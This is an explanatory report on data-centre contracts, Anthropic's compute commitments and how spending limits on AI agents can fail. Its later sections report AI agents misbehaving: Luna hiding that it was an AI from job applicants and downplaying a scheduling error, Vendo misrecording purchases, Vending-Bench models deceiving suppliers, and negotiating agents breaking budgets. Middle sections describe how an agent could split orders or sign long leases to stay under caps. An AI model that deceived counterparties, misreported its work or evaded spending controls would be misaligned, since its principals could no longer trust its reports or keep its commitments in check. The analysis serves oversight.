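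The National Law Review's *Before the First Shovel* (2026) describes owners who agree on standard terms with several contractors in a region before they have a project. As customers appear, the owner sends a contractor a notice to proceed with fitting out another hall or, in more complex versions, starting another building. The contractor bears the risk that wages and material prices rise while it waits, so it may keep its own fee fixed for a long time but reopen its subcontractors' prices much sooner.

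By the third phase, the paper that commits the owner may be a short notice referring to terms that other people negotiated a year earlier. It can look like routine administration, even though it commits the company to an entire building. (How such commitments add up is a separate problem.)

### Equipment ordered before the building exists

*Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor* (Adra, Geyer and Dahl, 2026) reports that transformers, switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects the electrical supply), generators and specialised cooling equipment can each take more than 24 months to arrive. If switchgear takes 24 months and construction takes 18, the owner has to order the switchgear at least six months before work starts on the site, and perhaps before the project has a permit or a finished design.

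Many owners therefore buy this equipment themselves. They can order before hiring a contractor, get discounts by buying for several projects, and avoid the contractor's markup, but they bear the loss if the equipment arrives late or no longer suits the design. Gilchrist and Sherwood recommend an early purchase order for a limited scope, which can later be amended to cover the rest. Adra and colleagues also recommend that the contract specify who owns and insures the equipment before installation, where it will be kept, and who pays for redesign if the supplier substitutes another model.

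Early equipment orders are probably the first large commitments in many projects. An owner who cancels one will usually lose the deposit and pay a charge that rises as manufacturing advances. The shortage that forces owners to order early may also help those who cancel, since another developer might take over their place in the factory's queue.

### Special-purpose companies and loans

Few developers pay for a large computing facility entirely from their own cash. In project finance, they set up a special-purpose company whose only business is one facility or one set of equipment. That company borrows the money, owns the assets and repays the debt from what its customers pay. The lenders have limited claims on the company's owners, so they depend heavily on its customers continuing to pay.

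In the second quarter of 2026, Meridian Arc sold $5.7 billion of bonds at a yield of 6.25 percent to fund a 430 MW campus in Indiana. CBRE reports that Fluidstack, a neocloud, had leased the whole campus. The bonds come to about $13 million per MW, well within Cushman & Wakefield's range for construction costs.

Companies also finance chips through leasing. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which summarises reporting by Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy chips and networking equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing the deal, and deliveries should begin in 2027.

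Broadcom has promised to cover the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for if Anthropic stops paying. If $10 billion were outstanding and the used chips sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the financiers would lose the remaining $2.75 billion. The most Broadcom could have to pay is about $43 billion.

| Contract | Usual parties | Payment up front | Length | Lead time | Cost of withdrawal |
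|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land option | Developer, landowner | Option fee | Months to a few years | Weeks to months | The fee |
| Grid connection | Developer, utility | Study fees and deposits | Life of the facility | 2 to 4 years or more | Fees, plus grid work already under way |
| Design and construction | Owner, designers, contractors | Little, then monthly payments | About 18 months or more | Months to choose a contractor | Work done, plus cancelled subcontracts |
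| Long-lead equipment | Owner or contractor, manufacturer | Deposit | Until delivery, plus warranty | Can exceed 24 months | A charge that rises over time |
| Chip lease | User, special-purpose company, chip supplier | Negotiated | About 5 years | Months to over a year | Usually the remaining rent |
| Operation | Owner, specialist operator | Little | Several years | Months before opening | Notice period or fee |
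| Loan or bond | Special-purpose company, lenders | Fees | Several years | Months | Fees before closing, the debt afterwards |

The figures for grid connections, equipment delivery, construction time and the length of the chip lease come from the sources above. The lease length matches that of Anthropic's lease. The other entries describe common commercial practice.

### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

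Anthropic has used nearly every contract in both tables. The public prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market blacked out the total of its computing commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A revised prospectus about a week later gave the total as $895.4 billion through 2045, for compute and chip deals that the company largely can't back out of, The Indian Express reports. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion, less than a tenth, falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

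How firmly these contracts bind Anthropic varies a great deal. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) gives the exit terms from an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, and later press reports give the newer amounts:

| Supplier | Reported amount | Exit terms in the earlier prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | None, except after a default |
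| Google | $121.3 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall in its spending |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |

The SpaceX and Microsoft deals have since grown from $84.5 billion and $31.4 billion, and their terms may have changed too. Still, a promise that the buyer can drop in 90 days commits it to much less than the headline figure. The $895.4 billion also leaves out some likely spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, neither with a fixed dollar commitment.

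Anthropic normally books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded supply in 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. It has also become more involved in building facilities. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners supply the property and power and run the sites day to day, while Anthropic leases the chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Anthropic has also started buying cooling systems so that operators can install its chips sooner. It originally wanted larger sites but is now open to ones as small as 50 MW.

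People arranged the deals that the press has described in any detail. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown went to xAI's offices in California in late March to negotiate with Elon Musk. Anthropic's case is therefore evidence of what a company can obtain through ordinary contracts when executives back them, but it offers little evidence of what an AI agent could do alone.

### Which steps an AI agent could complete

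The table below is an inference from how these contracts work. It assumes the company has given the AI agent an email account, a way to sign documents electronically and some spending authority.

| Step | What an AI agent could do by software or email | What would still involve a person |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips by the hour | The whole purchase, once the account is open | Identity and payment checks when opening the account; sometimes a review of large requests |
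| Rent chips for a year or more | Find suppliers, negotiate, sign and pay the deposit | Credit check, a guarantor's signature, a site visit if the supplier is unknown |
| Lease data-centre space | Compare sites, negotiate, prepare the lease | Credit check, site visit, usually an executive's signature |
| Secure land and power | Search records, approach owners, file applications | Land survey, identity checks at the sale, the utility's engineering study |
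| Obtain permits | Draft applications and answer written questions | Public hearings, inspections, the officials' decision |
| Design and build | Invite bids, compare them, issue work authorisations | Licensed engineers, builders, safety inspections |
| Order equipment and chips | Request quotes, place orders, track deliveries | Credit and export checks, factory tests, receipt of the goods |
| Borrow the money | Prepare forecasts and documents | Lenders' investigation, identity checks, signatures by company officers |
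| Operate the facility | Monitor equipment, schedule maintenance, order parts | Repairs, security, emergency response |

The law seldom requires a handwritten signature for these purchases, and most of the human involvement comes from lenders and landlords. A lender wants to know who owns the company and whether the person signing has the board's approval, while a landlord wants to see accounts. These checks would probably stop an AI agent that tried to start a facility through a new company with no money. They offer much less protection to a large company with excellent credit, because a landlord who is confident of being paid has little reason to ask whether the finance director knows about the lease.

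Some of the people involved could also, in effect, be working for the AI agent. It could use email to hire a surveyor to inspect the land or a lawyer to speak at the permit hearing. They would do real checks, but of the soil or the zoning rules rather than the company's authority schedule. A careful lawyer would ask who the client is and who gives the instructions, but a surveyor with a signed order and a paid deposit might not.

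Construction also keeps producing problems that need someone on site. Fluidstack objected to some of Anthropic's designs because power fluctuations could have cut off electricity and damaged equipment. In upstate New York, the developer TeraWulf was competing for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' new football stadium. TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for the names of electricians who would travel from elsewhere, and bringing them in raised the cost. An AI agent could have sent that request, but someone first had to know to ask the union. Today's AI agents might well work this out, though handling thousands of such problems in one project is much harder than making a single purchase.

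An AI agent seems very unlikely to take a facility from bare land to working chips without many people knowing. It could more plausibly make a large commitment after people have done the difficult parts. Suppose executives have signed a master agreement, the site has power and permits, and the company lets an AI agent order new phases when demand reaches a set level. The agent could then commit the company to another phase with one email. A 10 MW phase would cost $89 million at the low end of Cushman & Wakefield's range, excluding chips.

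## How commitments can outgrow the limits placed on them

A company that lets an AI agent order new phases of a facility will normally cap what the agent may spend. How well the cap works depends on whether it applies to the value of each order, the cash due this year, the contracts signed this year, or everything the company might still have to pay. Under any of the first three, the agent can stay within the cap and still commit the company to many times that amount.

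### Ten leases that respect every limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent lease data-centre space for up to $2 million a year per contract and $20 million a year in all. In January the agent signs ten leases, each for ten years at $2 million a year. The agent has stayed within both limits, but it has committed the company to paying $200 million over the decade.

A payment due in ten years takes less money to cover than the same payment due today, because the company can earn interest in the meantime. If it earns 4 percent and pays the rent at the end of each year, it needs about $162 million today to cover all ten leases, which is still about eight times the annual limit. (The calculation is $20 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04.)

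Whether the AI agent can sign more leases the following January depends on how the company worded the annual limit. If the limit covers all rent due in the year, the first ten leases have used it up and the agent can't sign any more. If it covers only new contracts, the agent can sign another ten leases that year and ten more the year after. With the third batch, the company has committed to $600 million in total, and its rent is $60 million a year under a $20 million limit. It has paid $60 million by then, so it still has $540 million to pay.

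A spending limit that counts all the rent due this year can still miss leases on unfinished buildings, because the rent may not start for years. An AI agent could sign many such leases without using any of this year's limit. Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), quotes Meta's 2025 disclosure of data-centre leases that begin in 2029.

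| What the company counts | Ten leases | Thirty leases over three years | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of one contract | $2 million each, allowed | $2 million each, allowed | The number of contracts and their length |
| Cash due this year | $20 million, allowed | $60 million, not allowed | Later years, and leases that haven't started |
| First-year cost of new contracts | $20 million, allowed | $20 million each year, allowed | Later years and older contracts |
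| Total exposure | $200 million | $540 million | Costs the company will need to pay but hasn't yet promised |

These sums would rent a fairly small facility. At the Northern Virginia rents from Data Center Frontier, $20 million a year pays for 9 to 10.4 MW. Ten separate leases would probably cost more per kilowatt. At CBRE's average asking rent for 250 to 500 kilowatts in late 2025, $196.25 per kilowatt per month, the same money would rent 8.5 MW. Thirty leases would rent roughly 25 to 31 MW. These rents do not include electricity or chips.

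### Two formulas for total exposure

Total exposure is everything the company could still have to pay under the contracts it has signed. The amount depends on whether the company keeps the contracts or ends them:

- **If every contract runs to term:** total exposure = remaining payments + the most the company could owe under guarantees.
- **If the company ends every contract now:** total exposure = the sum of the exit costs.

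The exit cost of a contract is the termination charge plus any guarantee payment that ending it triggers. If the company has no right to end the contract, or if completing it is cheaper, the exit cost is what the company would pay to complete it.

Suppose the company can end each lease by paying two years' rent. Leaving one lease would cost $4 million and leaving all thirty would cost $120 million, compared with $540 million for staying in all of them. The $540 million is what the company has promised to pay, and the $120 million is what it would lose if it changed its mind today. A finance director needs both figures, since a company that can't afford the exit cost is stuck with the leases.

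US federal agencies have to do a similar calculation. Under the recording statute, an agency must charge its full liability against its available funds when it signs a contract. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2016), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, explains that for contracts of up to five years, an agency may instead record the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of termination. That method would give $60 million for the ten leases, but they don't qualify because they run for ten years.

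Guarantees are easy to leave out because the company may never have to pay them. Meta's leases commit it to about $12.3 billion of rent for an initial four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta also guaranteed part of the buildings' value. If Meta leaves and the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount, it pays the difference. That amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it didn't think a payment was probable. Moody's explains that US accounting rules allow this. The first formula, however, would count the guarantee at its maximum, and Meta's total exposure on these leases could then be as much as $40 billion.

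Some promises have no maximum cost. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, a separate decision about the same agency, GAO found that the agency broke the law by accepting liabilities that had no fixed limit and were outside its control. For liabilities that did have a fixed limit, the agency should have recorded the full amount. A company could apply the same rule to an AI agent by counting each capped guarantee in full and not letting the agent sign uncapped ones.

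### Separate orders for one project

A buyer who wants more than the limit allows can place several smaller orders. Federal purchasing rules forbid this, according to *Short Take*, a note by the law firm Jackson Kelly on a purchase-card audit. Buyers still have a reason to split orders, because small purchases don't require competitive bids. The threshold for these "micro-purchases" rose from $2,500 in the 1990s to $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*.

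The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes a US National Archives employee with a $5,000 limit who paid for a single truck shipment with two charges one minute apart, for $3,209.77 and $2,584.94. The supplier had put both on the same invoice. This was the only split purchase among the 49 high-risk transactions the auditors tested. Auditors had warned the agency about split purchases in 2019, but it had not carried out their recommendations by August 2025.

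Other audits have found far more split purchases. The VA Office of Inspector General, which audits the Department of Veterans Affairs, counted 178, worth about $425,000, at one of the department's health care systems. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes another audit that flagged some 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million, or about $2,500 each. The auditors matched details such as the date, merchant and card number, a method that may count honest repeat purchases and would miss a buyer who spread one project over several months and suppliers.

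In a 2012 letter to Congress, the Pentagon's comptroller, Robert Hale, reported that staff at a US Army base in Grafenwöhr, Germany, had divided a building addition into four projects. Each stayed below the $750,000 ceiling for minor construction, but the violation came to $2,957,489, almost four times the ceiling. The Army found no wilful intent. Two officials received verbal reprimands, and the Army moved the job of placing such orders from the base to its Corps of Engineers.

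People can therefore split a project without setting out to break the rule. An AI agent might do so even more easily, since it normally divides a goal into tasks and could treat each task as a separate purchase. (This is an inference from how AI agents work rather than a finding from the audits.)

Counting the estimated cost of the whole project would catch order splitting. The Department of Energy's *DOE Financial Management Handbook* (2024) defines a minor construction project this way, so dividing the work into smaller contracts doesn't avoid the limit. A limit can also apply to spending that accumulates over time. In *Department of Commerce, Office of Inspector General*, which concerned a $5,000 threshold for spending on an official's office, GAO decided that an expense too small to cross the threshold still counted towards it for the rest of that official's tenure.

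Someone still has to decide what belongs to one project. The VA Office of Inspector General found that medical facilities had combined the work of seven minor construction projects into three that each exceeded the $10 million limit. In the lease example, ten halls in ten towns might be ten unrelated purchases or a single computing facility. If the AI agent assigns the project codes, it also decides which orders the company adds together.

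### Change orders

A change order amends a signed contract. It may add a door, replace a pump or double the floor area. The change often costs little compared with the original contract, and refusing it can stop the work, so people tend to approve it.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Minor Construction and Nonrecurring Maintenance Projects* (2026) examined five projects at a hospital in Fayetteville, Arkansas, whose estimated cost grew from $34.5 million to about $100 million. One of them, a renovation of a logistics area and a unit for sterilising medical equipment, was originally budgeted at $2.7 million and is now estimated at $28.9 million. The designers found that the site was too small, the hospital's engineers later more than doubled the floor area, and officials divided the project in two because funding was limited.

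A new mental health building at the same hospital had a budget of $9.5 million for the whole project, but the construction contract alone initially cost $12.4 million. Thirty-four contract modifications then added $2.6 million, an average of about $76,000 each.

The inspector general blamed incomplete designs and vague descriptions of the work, and found no attempt to get around a limit. Officials had approved much of the extra money along the way. The five projects came from a complaint, so they are weak evidence of how a typical project turns out, but they do show how far a project's price can rise after approval.

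To catch this, a company has to check the revised total against the limit each time, not just the change. Under the invented company's authority schedule, a department head may approve a $240,000 contract, but a later $15,000 change should go to the finance director because it takes the total above $250,000. Congress applies a version of this rule to nuclear-security construction. The Secretary of Energy must report to Congress immediately if a revised estimate takes a minor project over the threshold, according to the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2743*.

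### Minimum purchases and renewals

A minimum-purchase clause commits the customer to pay for a set quantity even if it uses less. Minimum electricity charges in data-centre leases are one example.

Suppose the ten leases cover 9 MW, the company must pay for at least 70 percent of that power, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company would owe at least $4.4 million a year for electricity even if it never installed a server. Over ten years, that adds $44 million to the $200 million in rent. An AI agent that compared only the rents would miss this charge, and a spending limit that counted only rent would not cover it. The accounting rule is to add the minimum charge for the full term on the day the company signs.

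Renewals add years to a contract. Some contracts renew automatically unless the customer gives notice by a certain date, so a company can commit itself by doing nothing. Where the tenant has to choose, accountants include the renewal in the lease liability only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70 percent. A data-centre tenant can fairly say it isn't reasonably certain, because renewing usually also means buying new chips several years from now. But if it doesn't renew, it may have to pay on a guarantee like Meta's.

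A stricter rule would treat each renewal as a new purchase that needs its own approval. If the contract renews automatically, the company should count the next term as a commitment from the last day it can refuse renewal. The Supreme Court applied a similar safeguard to public money in *Leiter v. United States*, which GAO cites. A federal agency with one year's funding had signed a long lease. The court held that the lease bound the government for only that year unless the government acted again to extend it.

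### Purchases that make stopping look wasteful

A company shouldn't approve a facility that will cost $100 million and be worth $70 million when finished. But if it has already spent $40 million and can't resell what it has built, finishing is the better choice, because another $60 million gets it something worth $70 million. An AI agent could therefore make a sensible decision at every step and still complete a project that loses $30 million overall, especially if the first $40 million went out in small orders that nobody added up.

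People often keep paying for a project even when the next step is itself a bad investment. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a classic 1970s experiment, participants chose which division of a company should receive research money, learned how it had performed, and then divided a second sum. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Researchers have since described the same tendency in large construction projects, including the Sydney Opera House and Denver's airport. These case studies are weaker evidence than the experiment, because finishing a half-built airport may well be the right decision.

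Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated the experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model had $20 million to divide in the second round. Acting alone, it did roughly the opposite of what people did, giving the division it had originally chosen an average of $4.65 million if that division was failing and $14.41 million if it was doing well.

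The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 46.2 percent of trials when one advised and the other decided, and in 99.2 percent when they decided as equals. In another test, the researchers told the model that it was an executive going through a divorce, whose reputation and stock options depended on the failing division. It then gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. Since this was one older model spending imaginary money, the percentages probably don't carry over to current AI agents. A company that has several AI agents agree on purchases should still test them as a group, because good individual decisions may not predict what the agents do together.

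The leases could also create pressure to buy chips. Ten empty halls cost $20 million a year, so buying chips to fill them looks reasonable even if the company no longer needs the compute.

A company can reduce this pressure by capping how much it may commit before it knows whether the project works. The cap should include both the money already spent and the exit costs, because the company loses both if the results are bad. Suppose a six-month trial in one hall would show whether the company needs all ten. If the company leases only that hall and the trial fails, it loses $1 million in rent and $4 million in exit costs, compared with $50 million in total if it had leased all ten first.

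Waiting also costs money. Rents for deployments of 500 kW to 3 MW rose 7.9 percent in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE. A similar rise would add about $14 million to the cost of the other nine leases over ten years. On these figures, running the trial first is cheaper if the chance of failure is above about 24 percent. The calculation ignores interest and the value of starting sooner. It also assumes that the other nine halls will still be available, which is far from certain when so little space is vacant. A company worried about losing them could pay the landlord for an option to lease them later, and count only the price of that option towards the cap.

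### Whether finance departments already count this

A finance director might object that any competent department already works out what a ten-year lease will cost over its whole life, and that lenders and auditors ask for the figure anyway. This is largely true. Moody's could add up the $969 billion in lease commitments that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had at the end of 2025 because the companies disclose them. About $662 billion of that was for leases that hadn't started, so it appeared in the notes to their accounts but not yet as a liability on their balance sheets. Anyone who read only the balance sheets would have missed it, but the companies' finance departments plainly knew about it.

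However, an organisation can know the total cost of a commitment and still compare a much smaller number with its limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) signed a ten-year lease in July 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011) notes that the agency estimated its total obligation at $371.7 million or more but recorded $180,000, less than 0.05% of that amount. The SEC asked GAO for a ruling only after its own inspector general recommended doing so in May 2011.

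The SEC was not the only agency to do this. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, recorded its rent in increments of days, weeks, months or quarters. It accepted that it had set aside too little when it signed its Washington lease in 1994, more than 20 years before GAO ruled on the matter. The Chemical Safety Board also recorded a ten-year lease one year at a time, according to GAO. The General Services Administration, which leases offices for much of the government, lawfully records only the current year's rent on an ordinary lease, under its *Lease Obligation Statutes and Procedures*.

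Government agencies have a reason to count this way that most companies don't, because they receive much of their money one year at a time. These cases also became public because something had gone wrong, so we can't judge from them how common the problem is. They are still good evidence that professional staff can use the wrong number for years.

The finance director's reply also assumes that the contract reaches the finance department before anyone signs it. Many companies work out the whole-life cost when they approve a large purchase. An AI agent can sign a contract within its spending limit without that approval, so the company may not work out the whole-life cost until afterwards.

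## What AI agents did when they were given budgets

In April 2026 an AI agent called Luna opened a shop in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000 and a company credit card. It acted for Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. The money, suppliers and staff were real, so the shop is better evidence about spending authority than most laboratory tests.

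### Andon Market

The founders of Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease and told an AI agent named Luna to create a shop, spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the shop. Luna chose the name Andon Market, designed a logo and ordered books, candles, games and art prints. The founders helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with.

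Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired two people, though it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. Andon Labs formally employs and pays the two hires. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Luna also found painters and other contractors on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. An AI agent can therefore hire strangers for at least some physical work, such as painting a wall.

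The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three-year lease, which is more than two and a half times Luna's whole budget of $100,000. People signed the lease, but the budget alone might not have stopped Luna from signing it. The first year's rent is $90,000, so a $100,000 limit that counted only that year's cost would have allowed it.

It is less clear how much Luna decided alone after that. Moneywise quotes Petersson as saying that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, but also reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. About two weeks after the opening, Luna published a reply to sceptics, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, claiming that no human had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, or its deals to sell artists' work on consignment. These accounts are compatible if Luna places small orders alone and a person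 approves the large ones. Luna's account is weak evidence, though, because an AI agent may not know which of its orders somebody reviewed.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large unnecessary orders, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) gives the best-known example. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend and persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute. ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* reports that Luna once scheduled nobody for three days by mistake and that, according to Backlund, it then wrote several messages playing this down. A bad contract is harder to see than an overstocked shelf, and a principal that relies on an AI agent's own reports could miss one for much longer.

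Luna forgot shifts, and it also forgot the attendance policy it had written. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). An AI agent could forget a spending rule in the same way if the rule exists only in its notes or instructions.

Luna also applied for credit, according to bzh.life, citing Andon Labs. The site gives no amount or outcome and doesn't suggest that Luna acted against instructions. An AI agent that can borrow may be able to spend more than its principal gave it, so a budget should state whether borrowing is allowed.

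The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes $250 of that, so if Luna meant $500 in sales, only $250 would remain for wages and the cost of the goods, which seems too little for a shop with two employees. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders seem to have been right. In September, Slashdot linked to an SFGATE report under the title *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which continues "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". (The missing customers may only mean that the reporter came on a quiet day.)

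New shops often lose money, and the founders hadn't expected this one to make much. The loss is therefore weak evidence of whether Luna can be trusted with a budget. The unnecessary orders and misleading messages are better evidence, because they would matter even in a profitable business.

### Project Vend

Luna's predecessor, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius, stocked a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and set its prices as part of Project Vend, run by Anthropic and Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers about a month in the spring of 2025, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

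Most of its mistakes were about price. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius bought a batch that it sold for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a discount although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it didn't take up the offer. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. (Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* notes that Luna's shop sells tungsten cubes too.)

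Later in 2025 Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic partly credited better tools and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. It had also added a second AI agent as chief executive to keep Claudius in line, but this was less successful. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An employee also proposed a contract committing the business to buy a large quantity of onions months later at a fixed price, with no payment until then. Both AI agents were keen until somebody pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

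A version of Claudius in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom did much worse in late 2025. It had $1,000 and an AI chief executive. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ended in financial ruin. The journalists were trying to make it fail. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they talked it into giving away snacks and the PlayStation. They also showed forged board documents to the AI agents, and the chief executive eventually accepted them.

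Forgery worked less well in 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* asked Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter, and it also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. A single failed forgery isn't strong evidence that newer AI agents can spot forged approvals.

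Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once. It recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. If it had instead failed to record orders it had placed, it might have bought everything twice. A spending limit can't work properly if the AI agent keeps the only record of what it has committed to spend.

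Petersson, who runs the company that built the vending machine in Anthropic's office, told *Fortune* that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become boring, and that he didn't think humans could do much better. He gave no figures. He was more candid about Vendo, which he said was really good with a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

### Newer businesses and simulations

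Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. In its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh ones were spoiling. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas now display Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they call the "Hall of Shame". Mona lacked a reliable picture of the kitchen it was buying for, although its training presumably covered the fact that eggs need cooking.

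In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. The 15 businesses listed on the benchmark's page, including one that sells funeral programmes and another called Santa Picked Up, had made 12 sales in total. All 15 were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503 and totalling $2,742. These losses may be mostly start-up costs, and they may be small because the agents had little to spend.

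AI agents do far better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, then scores it on its bank balance after one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends in bankruptcy if the model can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

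OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 4.6, which Futurism had called a major improvement earlier in the year, had dropped to eighth with an average of about $8,000. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* takes its results from the same public ranking, so it isn't an independent check.

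The newest models also cheated their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ran each of the three models six times:

| Model | Average final balance | How it deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misstated agreed terms |

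The scoring probably encourages some of this. Andon Labs tells each model that it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year, and a business that keeps goods without paying for them has more money in the bank. The same scoring would reward an AI agent for signing contracts whose bills arrive after the year ends. A company that judges its AI agent on this quarter's cash would create the same incentives.

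AI agents that earned more haven't consistently behaved worse. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived less than its predecessors but also earned less, which suggested a trade-off between honesty and profit. But in the September post, Opus 5.5 earned the least of the three models and still deceived its suppliers. A company therefore can't treat soft bargaining as evidence that an AI agent is honest.

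### Bargaining with other AI agents

Vending-Bench penalises a model that runs out of money, but it wasn't designed to measure whether an AI agent stays within a spending limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested this more directly by having one AI agent sell to another. The 100 products were real and included electronics, cars and houses. The buyer was given the retail price and a budget it was not supposed to exceed. The seller was given the wholesale price and was not supposed to sell below it.

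The researchers tried five budgets for each product. For a laptop that costs $1,000 in the shops and $700 wholesale, the buyer would have $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 or $560. At $560 no price can satisfy both sides, so a buyer that obeys its instructions has to walk away.

Buyers sometimes agreed to pay more than their budget, and sellers sometimes sold below cost. Even when they stayed within budget, buyers with plenty to spend tended to settle early for a worse deal, and some paid more than the retail price. A generous limit can therefore cost the principal money even if the AI agent never exceeds it. This is a good reason not to tell an agent its full budget when it only needs to know what a fair price is.

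Stronger models got better deals, so a company with a weak AI agent may lose money to a supplier with a better one. The study used models that are now old, and newer ones may break their budgets less often. But the study leaves out most of what makes a compute contract hard to judge. The buyer negotiated one price for one product, with no minimum purchase, renewal clause or guarantee. An AI agent that stays within a $1,000 limit on a laptop might still misjudge how much a company could owe under a ten-year lease.

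*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a larger market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. Many of the customers' agents took the first acceptable offer, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. Manipulation also led some models to send their payments to malicious sellers. An AI agent that takes the first reply would gain little from asking many compute brokers for quotes.

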